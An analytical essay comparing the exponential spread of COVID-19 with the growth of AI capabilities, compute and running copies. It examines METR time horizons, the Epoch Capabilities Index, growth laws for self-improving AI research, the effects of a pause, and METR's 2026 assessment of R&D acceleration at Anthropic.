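Coogan's main objection is that infections can't grow exponentially for ever, because the virus runs out of people to infect. They follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. He is right that there was a limit, but his dates for the exponential phase, 2020 to about 2022, can't be literally right. If 300 infections doubled every three days, they would reach the whole world in eleven weeks. Infections instead came in waves, and changes in behaviour ended the first one long before the virus ran short of people.

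Whether the limit made delay cheap depends on how near it was. In the logistic model, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. If x is that share and r the initial growth rate, then

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x)

Under this equation the ratio x/(1 − x) grows exponentially all the way up the curve. A delay of d days multiplies it by 2^(d/T), where T is the initial doubling time. The table shows the effect of a week's delay with a doubling time of three days, assuming for simplicity that action stops all further spread at once.

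| Share of the limit reached | Share reached a week later | Cost of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | ×4.8 |
| 10% | 36% | ×3.6 |
| 50% | 83% | ×1.7 |
| 80% | 95% | ×1.2 |

Without any limit on growth, a week's delay would multiply the toll by five. At 1% of the limit, it would still multiply the toll by 4.8. England was near the top of the table in March 2020, so a week's delay greatly increased the toll even though the curve was always going to flatten.

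By Coogan's own figures, the limit for AI is much further away. He treats the power of AI as a function of the energy it uses. Humanity uses about a ten-trillionth of the sun's output and devotes less than 1% of its energy to AI, so he sees room for growth by a factor of about 10^15, or about fifty doublings. A limit that remote does not change the effect of a year's delay now.

Nearer limits could have more effect. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, criticises Shumer for ignoring shortages of data, diminishing returns from extra compute and the limits of current model designs. Pavón says that exponential curves in technology "hold until they don't". But the early part of an S-curve gives almost no hint of where it will bend. At 5% of the limit, the growth rate is only 5% lower than it was at the start. Someone who expects AI to level off soon therefore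 needs evidence about the particular bottleneck. AI could also already be dangerous by the time it levels off.

Coogan may agree with most of this. His practical point is that AI will reach daily life as a series of S-curves with bottlenecks between them, which will give people time to adjust.

### The slow road from invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest version of that argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades.

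In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan splits the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users try them, perhaps by making simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention doesn't make a hospital rewrite its procedures any sooner.

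None of this slows a virus, as Pavón also points out. COVID-19 made people ill without any organization having to approve it, so a forecast of infections could also serve as a forecast of deaths. Forecasts of AI's abilities have been a poor guide to its effects. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo imagined AI's progress up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he later acknowledged.

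They also think people confuse having access to AI with using it. OpenAI can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after it first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Among American doctors, the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

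The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically in 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Most users had never picked a different model from the menu, and a change to the product removed the need to. Other barriers last much longer. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known. How long a barrier lasts seems to depend on whether a software company can remove it on its own.

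Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and even if AI begins to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything at once. They are still following the question of whether it can, and *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 called *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

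Slow adoption also means uneven adoption. Coogan goes through his friends' jobs and finds that a surgeon's patients still want a human to operate, and that parents won't leave their children with a humanoid robot. Anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone, whereas coding agents matter first to people who work with software. This is a fair answer to Shumer's advice that everybody should act now, but a weaker one to the case for early action by governments, because they had good reason to act early on COVID-19 even though its danger was also very uneven, far greater for care home residents than for the young.

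The larger gap in the argument is deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their account of the labour market, where unemployment was still below 5% and even jobs that had seemed vulnerable were growing, but does not share their confidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They answer that their argument about slow adoption never covered these risks. Attackers can do damage with a new model without waiting for any institution to change how it works. For misuse, they rely on a separate claim that defenders can keep up if society invests in defence.

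### What early action can cost

Chilson and Frazier object to the comparison because of its effect on readers. They argue that an essay that opens with a pandemic that killed millions will frighten people into pressing legislators to restrict a technology that could help them. As examples of such help, they describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's life-threatening illness and find experts who could treat it, and a hospital system that uses AI to pick out urgent messages from thousands of patients. They instead favor tax credits for training workers in AI and more laws like Montana's, which limits government restrictions on the use of computing.

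Nobody wanted a COVID-19 infection, so the only harm in preventing one came from the measures themselves. A restriction that delays AI also delays whatever good it would have done, and the formula for the harm of a late response leaves that out. But a father's success with Gemini doesn't show that the harms of AI are small, or that they won't arrive before governments are ready. Shumer wants people to use AI more, so he and his critics are closer on this than the tone of their reply suggests.

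An early decision can also be a bad one. One of Patel's listeners proposed that a quick decision matters more than the best one, and the reply was that American health agencies had been quick. Early in 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided to develop its own test instead of using the World Health Organization's protocol, then contaminated the test, while the FDA kept private laboratories from making others. The country lost weeks in which it might have traced the first cases.

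Patel also tried out the idea that pausing AI development would resemble China's zero-COVID policy, which caused great hardship and held the virus back without eliminating it. On this view, only the vaccine mattered, and the equivalent for AI is research on how to align superintelligent systems. But the vaccine took time to develop and distribute, and people who avoided infection until it arrived were much better off. A pause in AI would likewise help if researchers used it to make progress on alignment. The listener who had raised containment wanted only the ability to shut down a dangerous system in an emergency, and Patel did not object to that.

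Instead of restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan propose what they call resilience. This means helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their software, and screening orders for synthetic biology so that would-be attackers can't easily get dangerous material. They admit that governments have done little of this, and warn that the damage will be greater if dangerous capabilities become widely available before these defences are in place. Their advice is close to what Krakovna wished governments had done about masks. Hospitals need defences before attackers have capable models, just as they needed protective equipment before the first patients arrived.

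## What grows in AI: capability scores, compute and running copies

How much time schools, hospitals and power companies have to prepare depends on how fast AI is growing, and that rate depends on what one measures. This was never much of a problem for COVID-19 because, although tests missed many cases, 2,000 infections meant twice as many infected people as 1,000.

The formula for the harm caused by delay needs a quantity like infections, where twice the number means twice as much of something. Temperature in Celsius doesn't work this way. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the scale's zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees. If every scale of AI capability is like Celsius, nobody can say whether a year of waiting multiplies capability or only adds to it.

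### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR's time horizon has familiar units, minutes and hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026. That version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are about as simple as looking up a fact, and 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

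METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks that yield no usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

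METR then runs the AI model on every task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which this chance is one half. METR also uses the same curve to find an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

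A horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

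The human times are also for people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who needs much longer than someone who already knows the code. Finally, a task must be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the problems among themselves and finish in an hour.

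### How fast time horizons have grown

METR gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The last column converts each into growth over a year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | ×17 |

After two years, horizons would be 13 times as long at the slowest of these rates and about 300 times as long at the fastest. The more recent trends are based on fewer models, and they depend on which tasks METR includes. On its earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering early estimates and raising later ones made the trend steeper, and the doubling time fell to 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161.

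In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes less because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

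METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, an error that would not cancel out. Those tasks would then look shorter than if the people who did the easy ones had done them, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's trend shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's data on 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compared that with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time for most task lengths, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

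Models crossed that easy stretch during the trend since 2023. GPT-4 started at about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025. Some of the growth in those two years probably took little improvement in the models. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes only nine months later, a doubling about every four months. All of that later growth was above the easy stretch, so the easy stretch can't be the whole explanation for the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that the horizons are calculated without the models' release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto an exponential curve.

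By early 2026 the test was becoming less reliable for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of growth at the rate since 2023. The range is wide partly because the suite has few very long tasks, and METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it added no more points to the chart for months.

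*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's new tests of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgment than on programming. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

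These judgments show which models are better, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate or a doubling time. METR's staff rated the test designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", which is a clear improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will stay hard to establish.

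### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures progress from scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, rather than by timing people. No single benchmark covers many years of models, because old models score near zero on tests hard enough for new ones, and new models get nearly full marks on tests that were informative for old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

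Each model m gets a capability C and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D. Their difference determines the score:

score(m, b) = σ(a·(C − D))

The function σ is the logistic curve, the same S shape as in METR's formula, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The number a measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark where a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit below that scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%, so a model that scores 88% is three units more capable than one that scores 27%.

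A computer estimates C, D and a together by finding the values that best fit all the scores from roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, so comparing an old model with a new one relies on intermediate models that share some benchmarks with each.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double all of them and halve a. Epoch AI has to set the zero and the unit by convention. It first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale so that the same model scored 150. A percentage increase in the ECI is therefore as arbitrary as a percentage increase in degrees Celsius, and we can only ask whether the index gains the same number of points each year.

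Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capability scores began rising faster in 2024, at about the time of the first reasoning models. It warns that the speed-up may be limited to subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use those checks in training. A second speed-up may have followed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report that Anthropic's models have gained points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

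### One trend on two scales

The chart of the ECI suggests steady, even unremarkable progress. On an ordinary axis, METR's chart stays near the floor for years and then shoots up. Gregory Lewis argues that these are much the same picture. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, starts from the two formulas. METR's can also take this form:

p = σ(a·(log h − log t))

The time-horizon model has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task in place of difficulty. If the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon h rises by two units every year, h doubles every six months. The same models' progress can then be correctly described by a straight line on a chart of log h or an exponential curve on a chart of h.

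ECI scores correlate closely with the logarithm of time horizons. Lewis also finds that the share of METR's tasks a model completes rises by about six percentage points each time its horizon doubles. Repeated gains of six points therefore correspond to repeated doublings of the horizon, so the same progress can be called linear or exponential depending on which measure is plotted.

Lewis suggests that a few more completed tasks go with a doubling in hours because the time a person needs for a problem rises much faster than its difficulty for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers in a second what a child works out in a minute. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers in an hour, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. Studies of how long people take over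 test questions also find that differences in ability multiply or divide the time. On tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors. So if AI improves by equal steps of difficulty, its horizon, measured in human hours, will grow exponentially.

Lewis illustrates the point with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had horizons of 293 and 719 minutes in a later version of METR's estimates. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone who used both would agree. But the example depends on a very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. Also, any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all its earlier growth, as infections did every three days.

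The ECI does not establish the right scale, because the size of its steps depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The steps also depend on the benchmarks, which people write to tell current models apart. Lewis thinks this might even explain the acceleration of 2024, but calls the explanation far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks concentrate on reasoning and separate models more sharply, and METR's suite similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Steady improvement could look faster once models moved from one set to the other. If so, the two measures share a flaw, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

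The comparison with COVID-19 depends heavily on the scale used to measure AI progress. Waiting another year adds about as many ECI points as the year before did, but it multiplies capability measured in hours of human work by four, seven or more. The scales suit different questions, so neither is simply right. Hours are a reasonable measure of how much work AI could take over, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a task twice as long usually costs about twice as much. There is no such unit for how much more intelligent the models have become. Lewis concludes that current measures can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

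### Benchmark tasks and the work inside AI companies

If hours of work are the right unit for some purposes, they should be hours of the work that people really do. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, argues that METR's hours do not measure such work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Naam uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. METR's old suite could no longer measure the newest models, so he uses others' estimates, made by converting ECI scores into horizons.

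For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The best model at the start of September 2026 has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The horizons implied by AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon overtakes human researchers, are also more than 100 times as long as those inside the two companies.

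METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, and most jobs have neither. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Part of the gap may come from how the two kinds of horizon are measured. METR times people who have never seen the code. If the companies' figures refer to staff who know it well, the same work counts as a much shorter task, and METR's engineers were ten times as fast as its contractors. The 80% threshold can also produce very low numbers. If one request in five fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing password or an instruction that nobody could follow, no model can do better than 80% even on the shortest tasks, and its 80% horizon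 is close to zero however capable it is.

The gap in level also matters less for the growth argument than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, capability on real work would grow as fast as benchmark scores and trail them by less than two years at the rate since 2023. Similarly, an epidemic that is a thirtieth of the size people thought, but still doubles every three days, reaches that size in 15 days.

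Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend or the AI 2027 forecast. If that continues, the doubling times in METR's table are too short for real work. But four months at one company is a short record, and staff choose which tasks to give the models. They probably assign harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, which holds the success rate down. The data give good grounds for doubting that AI can already do a day of ordinary research work reliably, but they are weaker evidence of how fast that is changing.

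### Compute and the number of copies

Other things in AI, such as compute, can be counted much as infections can. Each chip performs a certain number of operations per second. Since companies use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. The conversion is a little rough, but the total has a true zero, and twice the total means twice the computing power.

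The world's total AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year as chips become more numerous and better, so it doubles about every seven months. METR's time horizons have a similar long-run doubling time, but compute as a unit doesn't raise the same doubts. Total compute alone doesn't determine how much AI is available to do work, because developers use some of it to train new models and the rest can run a few large models or many small ones.

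A more telling number is how many copies of a model could work at the same time. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, much as it can open the same program on many computers. So:

potential running copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

The number of AI copies that could run depends on how much compute is available and how much each copy needs. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, for instance by training a small model to imitate a large one. If available compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and the compute needed per copy falls to a tenth, the number of potential copies grows 33-fold (3.3 × 10).

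If a company can devote a million H100-equivalents to a model and each copy needs ten, it can run 100,000 copies. If a year later it has 3.3 million H100-equivalents and a copy with the same abilities needs only one, it can run 3.3 million copies. At that rate, the number of copies doubles every 2.4 months.

The tenfold fall is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. In each row below, available compute grows 3.3-fold.

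| Compute needed per copy after a year | Growth in potential copies | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | ×1.65 | 17 months |
| The same | ×3.3 | 7 months |
| A third as much | ×10 | 3.6 months |
| A tenth as much | ×33 | 2.4 months |

The top row is there because the calculation for falling costs holds capability fixed. Copies of this year's best model may be cheap next year, but next year's best model may need more compute per copy than this year's did, especially if it spends longer on each problem. The number of copies at the frontier can then grow slowly while the number of copies at last year's level soars. (The same fall in cost also lets more developers run such a model.)

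Holding capability fixed brings back some of Lewis's problem, since someone has to decide when a cheaper model is as good as an older one. But they only have to judge whether the two models are equal, not how much better one is than the other. Even an imperfect test can support that judgment, though a small model may match a large one on benchmarks and still be worse at other work.

The result should also be treated as an upper limit because the chips have to be available, and someone has to want the work and pay for the electricity. A company that has been using half its chips for training can double its copies by stopping training, but it can do this only once. Copies are useful in proportion to their number only when they can divide the work. A thousand copies can look through a thousand documents at once, but they help much less with a fault in a program where each repair reveals the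 next problem. This is why METR refuses to add up short tasks into a long one. More copies and longer horizons are different kinds of growth, and both can happen together.

### Converting the clocks

The fivefold growth in one week of March 2020 is about two and a third doublings, so a quantity takes about two and a third times its doubling time to grow fivefold.

| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow fivefold |
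|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 infections, early March 2020 | 3 days | 1 week |
| Potential copies, if compute per copy falls tenfold a year | 2.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Time horizons, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 7 months |
| Time horizons, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 10 months |
| Time horizons, trend from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 15 months |
| Total AI compute | 7 months | 16 months |

A doubling time of 3.6 months is halfway between the two recent trends in time horizons. At that pace, time horizons grow fivefold in about 8.4 months. The fastest AI growth in the table is still more than twenty times slower than the virus's.

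Information about AI therefore goes out of date more slowly than case counts did in 2020. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and at the rate since 2023, horizons grow by about 8% in two weeks. Delays are longer when METR runs out of suitable tests. It added the last point to its old chart on 8 May 2026 and published its new results on 20 November, 196 days later. In that time, horizons would double at the long-run rate, or nearly triple at the rate since 2023.

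## Whether AI growth feeds itself as infections do

Infections and AI compute have both grown exponentially, but for different reasons. Infections doubled every three days in March 2020 because infected people passed on the virus. AI compute doubles about every seven months because companies keep buying chips, and a chip does not produce more chips. Both appear as straight lines on a logarithmic chart, so to find out whether growth feeds itself, we have to ask what would happen if some of the existing infections or chips disappeared.

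### Switching off half

Suppose health officials could find and isolate half of the people infected with COVID-19. New infections would roughly halve, because those people were causing about half of them. If nothing else changed, the outbreak would still be half its expected size a week later and a month later.

If companies switched off half of all running copies of AI models, the effect on AI progress would depend on what those copies did. Many copies summarise documents, answer customers or write software for businesses that have nothing to do with AI research. Switching those off would slow AI progress only to the extent that their earnings pay for research, whereas losing copies that do AI research would slow it directly.

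Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue gives AI companies more money for compute, which goes into better models. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early figures for 2026 implied 8-fold growth over the year. Much of the increase comes from Anthropic, whose revenue grows about tenfold a year and makes up a rising share of the total.

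But this link is slow, because new data centres take a long time to build, and loose, because investors also put up money for revenue they expect years from now. Switching off customers' copies might even speed up research in the short run, because it would free chips for training new models, whereas isolating a patient does not help the virus spread.

### Three growth laws

Let C be capability on a scale where ratios mean something, such as time horizons in hours. If outside investment drives the growth, then

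dC/dt = gC

where dC/dt is the rate at which capability rises, and spending sets g. Epidemiologists use the same equation for the early weeks of an outbreak, with r in place of g, but the two cases differ once someone removes part of the stock. If half the world's AI chips failed tomorrow and companies kept to their purchasing plans, the stock would be back to 75% of its expected level after one doubling time and 94% after three. An epidemic that lost half its infections would still be at 50%. (Strictly, the equation describes investment-driven growth only while nobody disturbs the stock, since purchases follow a plan and not the number of chips already installed.)

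If more capable AI does more of the research, then

dC/dt = kC^(1+φ)

Here k sets the pace, and φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level already reached. At φ = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth, as in an epidemic. When φ is above 0, each doubling is shorter than the last by a factor of 2^φ. At φ = 1 the equation becomes dC/dt = kC², and its solution is

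C(t) = C0 / (1 − kC0·t)

where C0 is the level at the start. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then one and a half, and all the doublings together take only 24 months. At that date the formula gives infinite capability. Real AI would first run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, but the formula gives no hint of when.

φ can also be below 0. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. If AI's help does not make up for this, doublings get longer even while AI does much of the research. Nobody knows the value of φ with any confidence. Ho and Whitfill, who ask how much a million superhuman AI researchers would speed up AI progress, think that the existing debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. They recommend experiments as the best way to improve it.

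Growth towards a limit follows the S-curve that Coogan described, and delay matters less as capability approaches the limit. The table shows how much capability grows during a six-month delay under each law. Under the first two laws, capability takes a year to double from its starting level. Under the third, it starts halfway to its limit and would double in a year if the limit were far away.

| What drives or limits growth | Delay starts now | Delay starts after 12 months | Delay starts after 16 months |
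|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investment | ×1.41 | ×1.41 | ×1.41 |
| AI research, φ = 1 | ×1.33 | ×2 | ×4 |
| A limit, already half reached | ×1.17 | ×1.11 | ×1.09 |

At first, delay does slightly less harm when AI does the research than when investment drives growth, so a government with only a few months of data could easily mistake one kind of growth for the other. Sixteen months later, a delay of the same length does nearly three times as much harm.

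The best remedy also depends on what drives the growth. A government can slow investment-driven growth by limiting spending or the supply of chips, and self-feeding growth by limiting the use of AI in research.

### What a halt leaves behind

Infections fall once people stop passing on the virus, but existing AI models keep their abilities when development stops. A pause can therefore only prevent further growth.

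A pause may not hold back AI progress for long. Suppose governments ban the training of more capable models for a year but let companies keep buying chips. At the current growth rate, the world would have 3.3 times as much AI compute when the ban ended as when it began. Researchers might also spend the year testing ideas on small models, then use all the successful ones at once. If developers caught up with the old trend within three months of the ban's end, they would have made fifteen months of progress in three. People would have less time to study each new level of capability before the next one arrived. On this argument, a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress.

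But catching up would only return capability to the old trend, not push it higher. Even if developers caught up completely, capability would have been lower for the whole fifteen months, and people could have used that time to prepare. The pause would leave the world worse off only if the harm from the sudden jump outweighed the benefit of that preparation.

Chips and ideas also might not accumulate at the usual rate during a pause. Companies buy chips because they expect to train and sell better models, so a pause that looked likely to last would reduce their orders. Some ideas can only be tested in large training runs, which the pause would forbid. If AI does much of the research, the lack of better models would slow the discovery of new ideas, although researchers could still use existing models. Governments could also limit chip production, or raise the permitted level of capability in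 steps after the pause. The catch-up argument is therefore strongest against a short training ban with a fixed end date.

The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if competitors near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. This argument is fair if money and customers would move to a competitor, but weaker if the company's own models are doing an unusual amount to speed up research.

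### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Steady exponential growth in time horizons corresponds to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Self-feeding growth with φ above 0 would make the line steeper over time. The line has become steeper at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees' work. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR's staff estimate that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic's rate of progress is roughly double what it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

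The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

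The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and then continued at its earlier rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. Adding the most recent of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

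A steeper line shows that progress has become faster, but not that AI is the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

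Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything nonpublic, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capability and safety research. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

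METR's access nevertheless revealed more than Anthropic had told the public. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's confidential report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

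In May, METR (2026) had raised a related objection to Anthropic's February risk report, saying the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself. In the November assessment, METR found a large acceleration at a company whose AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

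### From twice the progress to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must make researchers far more than twice as fast to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of developers' methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

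Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling output requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra then raises the figure to account for the easy ideas that researchers have used up during months of faster progress, and arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten. This would be as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days to work in each calendar day.

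Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. But METR's May review had found problems with Anthropic's staff surveys, including small samples and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as many lines of code per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speed-up in everything the staff did as very unlikely.

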